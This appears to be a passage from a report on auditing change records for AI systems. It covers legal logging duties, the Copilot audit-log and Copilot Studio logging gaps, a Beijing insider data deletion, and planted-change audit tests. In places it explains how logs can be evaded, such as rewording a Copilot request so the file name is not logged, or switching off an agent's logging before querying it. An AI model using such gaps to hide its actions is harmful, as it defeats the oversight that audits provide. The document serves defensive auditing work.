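The guidelines also call for an independent audit at least once a year, and for auditors to compare the provider's list of models with its training logs and release pipelines. The guidelines are voluntary and written for companies that develop models. The insurer could use them to decide what to ask its supplier for.

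### The duties compared

| Source and status in December 2026 | What to record | How long to keep it | Who must be told, and how fast | Must the log be tamper-evident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic event logs; relevant changes, in the technical documentation | Logs 6 months; documentation 10 years | National authority or AI Office: 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
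| EU code for general-purpose models; voluntary | Serious incidents; updates to safety reports | Incident records 5 years | AI Office: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No |
| California's SB 53; in force | Safety framework; no set log | No period for logs | Office of Emergency Services: 15 days; suitable authority: 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Much as in California | No period for logs | State: 72 hours | No |
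| DORA, EU financial firms; in force | Changes to information systems; security events | The firm decides, based on risk | Financial supervisor: 4 hours after classification as major, 24 hours after awareness at most | Protection against tampering, by any suitable method |
| UK code and EN 304 223; voluntary | Changes to prompts and configuration; actions of the system and its users | No set period | No fixed deadline | No |
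| NIST SP 800-53; mandatory for most US federal systems | Chosen events; configuration changes and decisions | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Cryptographic protection for high-impact systems only |
| ISO/IEC 42001; voluntary | Events, at least while the system is in use | The organisation decides | Users, under the organisation's own plan | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines; voluntary | Model versions, changes and approvals | No set period | No fixed deadline | Signatures on weights and checkpoints, not specifically on logs |

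An organisation could comply with most of these rules using a log that its own administrator could rewrite without leaving a trace. Even DORA, which requires logs to be protected, doesn't require that an outsider be able to detect an alteration. An organisation that wants its records to convince a court or a customer therefore has to go beyond its legal duties, for example by giving its outside auditor the hourly digests.

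## How audit trails fail and how an auditor tests them

The insurer's outside auditor can use the hourly digests to confirm that nobody has edited the log, but the digests would not help if the release gateway had never written the entry for 14 March. Audit trails often fail without forgery, because a program doesn't record an event, a clock runs slow, or an alert goes to a mailbox nobody opens.

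Such failures can last for months, because a log with missing entries looks much like the log of a quiet period. To find them, an auditor usually has to plan a specific action, carry it out, and then look for it in the trail.

| Failure | How it arises | How it shows | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events never emitted | Developers wrote no code to log them, or covered only some routes | The system changes but no entry appears | Make one change of every kind, by every route, and search the log for each |
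| Logging switched off or broken | A full disk, an expired password, a software update, an intruder | Silence that resembles a quiet night | Stop the logging on one server and time how long staff take to notice |
| Shared accounts | Default logins; access tokens stored in scripts | One account active in two places at once | Pick ten entries and ask who was behind each |
| Clocks that disagree | Servers that don't synchronise; mixed time zones | Effects that seem to precede their causes | Trigger one event that several systems record, and compare the times |
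| Access not withdrawn | People change jobs and nobody closes their accounts | Logins by people with no current reason to use the system | Ask people who have moved to try their old logins |
| Records held only by a supplier | The organisation uses a hosted model or tool | Requests for records go unanswered during an incident | Request the records of an ordinary day and time the reply |
| Alerts nobody reads | Too many false alarms; staff who leave | Alerts that stay open for days, or that staff close in batches | Plant a change and time the first human response |

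### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's documents, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record each file it opens for a user. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training firm Pistachio, was generating log entries to test a product his firm was developing. He noticed that if he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log didn't show that Copilot had opened the file.

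Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes the log as empty in these cases. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the log did contain an event, but without the file's name. A blank field is harder to notice than a missing entry because the sequence numbers have no gap and a hash chain over the entries passes every check.

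Korman reported the flaw immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full repair for 17 August. Office 365 IT Pros then asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and found the file's details in the log. This test used only one prompt, so it confirms that the original trick had stopped working but is little evidence of whether other wordings would still work.

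The flaw was at least a year old by then. heise's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, a founder of the security firm Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024.

Korman thought customers should know about the flaw, but Microsoft told him on 14 August that it had no plans to inform them. It also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft first explained that customers didn't need to do anything because they would receive the repair automatically. But it had promised a year earlier to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers don't need to act. When Korman pointed to this policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that the refusal fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. He points out that some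 companies rely on the log to meet health-privacy rules, and that courts use audit logs as evidence.

Korman has the better argument. An automatic repair is enough for most software flaws, but it can't put missing file names back into old log entries. A customer who knows about the gap can mark the period as unreliable and look for other evidence. Otherwise, the customer may rely on the log to assure a regulator that a departing employee never opened a file.

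The flaw concerned reading files, and neither Korman nor heise reports that it hid a change. It still matters for change records because users could affect the log's record of their own actions by rewording a request. Many organisations now let AI agents edit prompts, code and settings on request, and an agent's log of its edits could have the same weakness. Intruders also tend to read files before changing them. Someone planning to alter the insurer's prompt might first ask an assistant to summarise the release instructions, and that request may be the earliest trace of the plan.

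### Missing change records in Copilot Studio

Less than two weeks after the scheduled repair, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a similar gap in the change records of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Microsoft's documentation listed the administrative actions that Copilot Studio logs by default. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how the researchers checked that list. They created a new agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive and searched the log.

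The audit trail did not record four kinds of change: altering an agent's authentication, altering its conversation logging, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version. An attacker with permission to edit an agent could have removed the login requirement, switched off the conversation log and published the result, then questioned the agent anonymously about the company's internal data. Neither the changes nor the conversations would have left the usual records.

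Microsoft repaired the logging in October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of event were reaching the log. In November two of them were missing again. By January one of those two was appearing some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem, although Datadog was still seeing it.

An auditor who had tested Copilot Studio once, in mid-October, would have passed it. Auditors therefore need to repeat such tests on a schedule and after every software update, and to run each test several times on the same day. If an event reaches the log half the time, a single test has an even chance of missing the fault, but five tests would all miss it only about 3% of the time.

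### Logs that organisations thought they kept

Brandy Wityak leads work on complex incidents at LevelBlue, a security company. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, she describes responding to incidents involving shadow AI, the AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Many times, her team has asked an organisation for logs and been told three days later that it can't find them, or that it thought it had stored them but hadn't. Some organisations wrongly believed they were logging certain events.

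Wityak gives no figures, and organisations that call in outside responders may keep worse records than others. But her account matches the Copilot Studio case, where Microsoft's documentation gave customers reason to believe the log was complete.

She says that firewall records of connections to AI services are usually the first to disappear. They are often the clearest evidence of what data left the organisation and when. For changes to an AI system, the equivalent would be short-lived records such as release job logs, which the insurer needed to trace job 7716.

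A retrieval drill is an easy way to find out whether old records are missing. The auditor picks a date, say eleven months ago, and asks staff for every change made to the filters that day, the approvals for those changes, and the full text of the prompt then in use. Staff may take three days to discover that the records don't exist, and it is better to learn this in a drill than during a real investigation.

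Logging that stops working is harder to notice, because even a working log sometimes goes a while without new entries. The insurer makes about 50 changes a day. If they came at random times, about three hours in every day would contain no changes, so an alarm for every hour without an entry would soon annoy the people who receive it. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a dummy entry that each program writes every few minutes, with an alarm if one fails to arrive.

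A heartbeat shows only that the connection to the log works. In Datadog's test, the log recorded the agent's creation but not the four other kinds of change. Heartbeats would still have arrived normally throughout the test because the connection was working.

Wityak also warns against documenting gaps and then ignoring them, which she has seen harm companies with regulators and affect their insurance cover. For each gap, she advises recording why the organisation hasn't fixed it yet, what protects the organisation in the meantime and when it will review the gap. The insurer's auditor should ask for these records at the start and test whether they are complete.

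### People and times that the trail gets wrong

An entry in the audit trail can be misleading if several people share the account it names. To test for this, the auditor can pick ten entries at random and ask the insurer to name the person behind each, with evidence. The insurer could not have done this for release job 7716.

Clock errors matter most when the insurer compares approvals with changes. Suppose the ticketing system's clock runs four minutes slow. A manager approves a change at 02:13, three minutes after it went live at 02:10. The ticket shows 02:09, so the change passes reconciliation as approved in advance. If the clock ran four minutes fast, an approval at 02:08 would show as 02:12 and cause a false alarm. Staff will investigate the false alarms and correct the fast clock, but nothing alerts them to the slow one. A shared trail with sequence numbers avoids the problem.

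### The Beijing deletion

In 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang joined a Beijing technology company, in a department that used AI to make short dramas. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In three notices between 23 July and 5 August, the department told its staff to move their data from server cluster A to server cluster B and said that it would lose access to cluster A after the move. Wang and his colleagues replied "received".

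On 3 September Wang's old account and password still worked. He logged in to cluster A, looked for his department's folder and didn't find it. He then tried to list the files of the AI games department, which used the same cluster. When the system was slow to respond, he used full administrator rights to run a command that deleted everything in the folder, then went home.

The command ran for 17 hours before the company's operations staff noticed a problem. They traced the command to Wang's computer and stopped it, according to the technology news site IT之家 (IT Home). By then the department had lost about 89 terabytes of data, including training data and its own models for generating and rendering 3D images, and its research stopped.

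On 4 March 2026 a court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan (roughly $30,000). A higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June. China's Supreme People's Procuratorate published the case on 4 August, and National Business Daily's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) calls it Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

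Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors found messages showing he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he was clearing space for the acquaintance's model. More than a month after the deletion, he told the acquaintance in a message that he would dare to do it again. The company could trace the command through its systems, but the evidence of motive came from private messages that no audit trail would contain.

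Two failures made the loss so large. First, the company had told staff that their access would end, but nobody had closed Wang's account, which could delete another department's files. Any member of his team could have exposed this by trying to log in during the four weeks after the last notice. Second, the deletion ran overnight and nobody stopped it. If the rate was even, it removed about 5.2 terabytes an hour, so a response within 15 minutes would have limited the loss to about 1.3 terabytes.

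The company took 17 hours to notice that a whole department's files had been deleted, even though that is a very conspicuous change. It would be unlikely to notice one altered line in a prompt any sooner unless a program was checking for it.

### Suppliers' records

When a supplier holds the only records, its customers can't run most of these tests themselves. Copilot's customers could at least compare the log with what they had just asked Copilot to do. The insurer has no comparable way to check its model supplier's releases.

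The insurer can still test whether the supplier would produce records when needed. It picks a model update the supplier has announced publicly and asks for the change record, which should give the time, the digests before and after, and which servers switched first. Because the insurer already knows the update happened, an empty or vague answer reveals a gap. The insurer should run this test on an ordinary day, when a slow answer does no harm.

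### Tracing in both directions

An auditor also traces a sample of changes from end to end, in both directions, because testing single failures doesn't establish that the whole trail works.

To trace backward from a live component to its approval, the auditor:

1. picks a component at random and reads it from a running server, not from the organisation's inventory;
2. computes its digest and finds the change record that put it there;
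3. finds the approval and checks its digest, date and scope;
4. confirms that the approver had the authority on that date, and asks what the approver actually read.

To trace forward, the auditor picks an approval at random, finds the change it authorised, and checks that the change went live everywhere it should have. If a later version has replaced it, the auditor checks that the later version has its own approval.

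Backward and forward traces each reveal faults that the other misses. On 14 March, an auditor tracing backward from the insurer's system prompt would have reached version 32 and found no approval for it. A forward trace starts from an approval, so it could not have led to version 32. But tracing forward from CH-874, the approval for the new serving image, would have led the auditor to the one server still running the old image. Forward traces also reveal approved safety repairs that somebody blocked, which leave nothing unusual on the servers.

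The hourly reconciliation already compares digests for every component, so the auditor uses the sample mainly to check that an approver read the text, that the approver still held the job, and that the program's list of servers is complete. The reconciliation depends on all three assumptions, and the auditor should be especially suspicious of the last. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an audit establishes that a company's flagship system is well controlled but misses a riskier one elsewhere. The insurer's auditor can look for unlisted servers in the cloud provider's bill, which includes a charge for each server.

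As with training steps, a random sample will probably miss a single bad change. A sample of 59 of the insurer's 1,500 monthly changes has only a 4% chance of including it. The sample instead measures how often the process fails.

### Planting harmless changes

To find out how often the trail misses an unauthorised change, the auditor can make some. The insurer's auditor might agree with a senior manager on a set like this:

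| Planted change | Route | Control that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| One word of the prompt replaced by a synonym, with no approval | Release gateway | The gateway's refusal |
| An extra space at the end of the prompt | Direct edit to the database | Hourly reconciliation |
| A new tool description that cites a genuine approval for something else | Release gateway | The digest in the approval |
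| An old filter on a server that handles no customers | Login to the server | Hourly check of every server |
| A login with the account of someone who has changed teams | Ordinary login page | Closed account, or an access alert |

Suppose the auditor plants n changes and the insurer catches them all. If the true miss rate is p, and each change has the same independent chance of being missed, the probability of this perfect score is (1 - p)^n. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect score one time in 20:

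```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05     so     p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Planted changes, all caught | The miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A trail that catches all 30 changes an auditor plants may still miss nearly one change in ten, because a trail with that miss rate would get a perfect score one time in 20. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, the auditor must plant 59 changes and the trail must catch them all.

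One miss in 30 planted changes raises the bound to about 15%, and an auditor who plans to tolerate one miss needs to plant 93 changes to bring it down to 5%. The cause of the miss usually matters more than the new percentage. If reconciliation skipped one server because of a typo in its address, every change on that server would have gone unnoticed.

The calculation is most useful for intermittent faults and for steps that depend on people. Many logging faults, however, occur every time. If nobody has configured the insurer's database to record edits, it will miss every edit, and one test will expose this. It makes sense to plant one change of every kind first, then use the remaining tests on the steps that succeed only some of the time.

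The auditor should also score each stage separately: whether an entry appeared, whether a program raised an alert, whether a person opened it, and whether that person responded sensibly. Suppose all 59 changes reach the log, 58 cause an alert, and staff open 41 of the alerts within a day. The insurer then has little reason to buy better logging software, because it needs fewer false alarms or more people to read the real ones.

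The insurer would take about seven months to plant 59 changes at two a week. Its release software will probably change in that time, and tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Planting all 59 within a month would avoid this, and they would make up 4% of that month's changes.

### Why test changes must resemble real ones

The 5% bound applies only to changes like those the auditor planted. Suppose the insurer's trail catches every unapproved change that goes through the gateway but only a fifth of direct edits to the database. An auditor who plants all 59 changes through the gateway will report a miss rate of at most 5%, but the trail would miss four out of five edits that an intruder made directly to the database.

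Spreading the tests evenly doesn't fully solve this. If the auditor divides 60 changes among six routes and the audit trail catches them all, the upper bound on the miss rate for each route is still 26%. Intruders also don't pick routes at random, and may well look for the weakest one. The auditor should therefore plant more changes through the routes that a knowledgeable insider would choose.

The timing of a test matters as much as its route, because a test at eleven on a Tuesday morning would show only how well staff respond when they are at their desks. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of the week. Version 32 went live at 02:10, and the Beijing deletion ran overnight.

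Staff also behave differently if they know a test is on, so the people who read the alerts shouldn't know the dates. The planted changes shouldn't come from an account called "audit-test" or have the word "test" in the reason field. That field should contain the kind of reason given for real changes, such as an urgent fix.

A realistic test can do harm. A new line in a prompt may affect customers unexpectedly, as Anthropic found with its request for shorter answers. Adding a space or swapping in a synonym is safer, and anything stronger should be tested on a server with no customers. These mild edits test the digests, the log and the alerts, but testing whether a behavioural check would notice a harmful instruction requires a separate trial on an isolated copy.

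Secrecy also means that someone caught making an unauthorised change could claim it was part of the audit. The auditor should write the full list of planted changes beforehand and put its digest in the trail, so that nobody can add to the list unnoticed. Responders should treat a change as real until the auditor confirms that it is on the list. After the audit, a new entry in the trail should mark each planted change as a test, so that later investigators don't mistake it for a real one.

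An internal audit team is well placed to plant changes every week, because it knows the systems and is always there. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists logs, monitoring systems and codebases among the information such a team might examine, and includes continuous auditing as a possible schedule. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to convince outsiders on its own. The insurer can get some of the benefits of both internal and outside audit if the outside auditor chooses the changes and keeps the list, and the insurer's own team plants them.

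### What outside auditors need to see

How much an outside auditor can conclude depends on which records the organisation hands over and who selects them. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Their feasibility estimates date from January 2026.

| Level | Access to records | What can still escape the auditor | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
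| AAL-1, a few weeks or months | Written statements from the company; some internal documents; several model versions through an API | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, months | Samples of training and testing logs; decision records; past incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
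| AAL-3, years | Detailed logs with cryptographic provenance; any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that includes the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware attestation; inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

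An auditor at AAL-1 can't meaningfully test an audit trail, because the evidence is the company's own written statement that it logs every change. Tracing changes in both directions requires at least AAL-2. Auditors at that level also build statistical signatures of a model's behaviour, to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

An important weakness of AAL-2 is that auditors assume their samples are representative. If the company picks the samples, it can leave out records that are embarrassing or just hard to find. The first transcripts that METR received from OpenAI, for example, left out most of the relevant activity. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs for the highest levels of assurance, but it takes so little effort that there is little reason to reserve it for those levels. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company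 refuses access without a good reason.

Their scheme includes attacks on the verification mechanisms only at AAL-4. Planted changes are a simpler form of such a test, and an organisation like the insurer can use them before reaching that level. The insurer has one assistant, a handful of servers and 50 changes a day. Its auditor needs a full copy of the change log and approvals, direct read access to the running servers, a list of every account that can alter them, and permission to plant changes without telling the staff who respond.

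Frontier developers have stronger reasons to restrict access, since their weights and training methods are valuable. A pilot in August 2026 showed one way to test a model despite such restrictions. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a form of confidential computing. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran.

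The pilot tested a model's answers, not its change records, but the same arrangement could in principle let an auditor run a reconciliation program over logs that the company won't hand over, and receive only the list of mismatches. It wouldn't reveal events that the company never logged. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) also describes limits to the pilot's guarantees: AVERI agreed to go ahead although nobody could inspect all of the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running. The computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review.

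Training records are still the hardest records for outsiders to obtain. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposed in July 2026 that outside assessors should examine training runs as well as finished models. The assessors would review every point where the developer branched a run, added a dataset or changed a training environment, along with what staff had seen and how they responded. They would need a detailed audit trail to do this, and few outsiders have been allowed to read one. MINT Research reports that when METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, the scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training.

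An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from 1 January 2028 and to publish summaries. These are compliance audits, so a developer could pass one without anyone planting a test change, unless its auditor insists on it.
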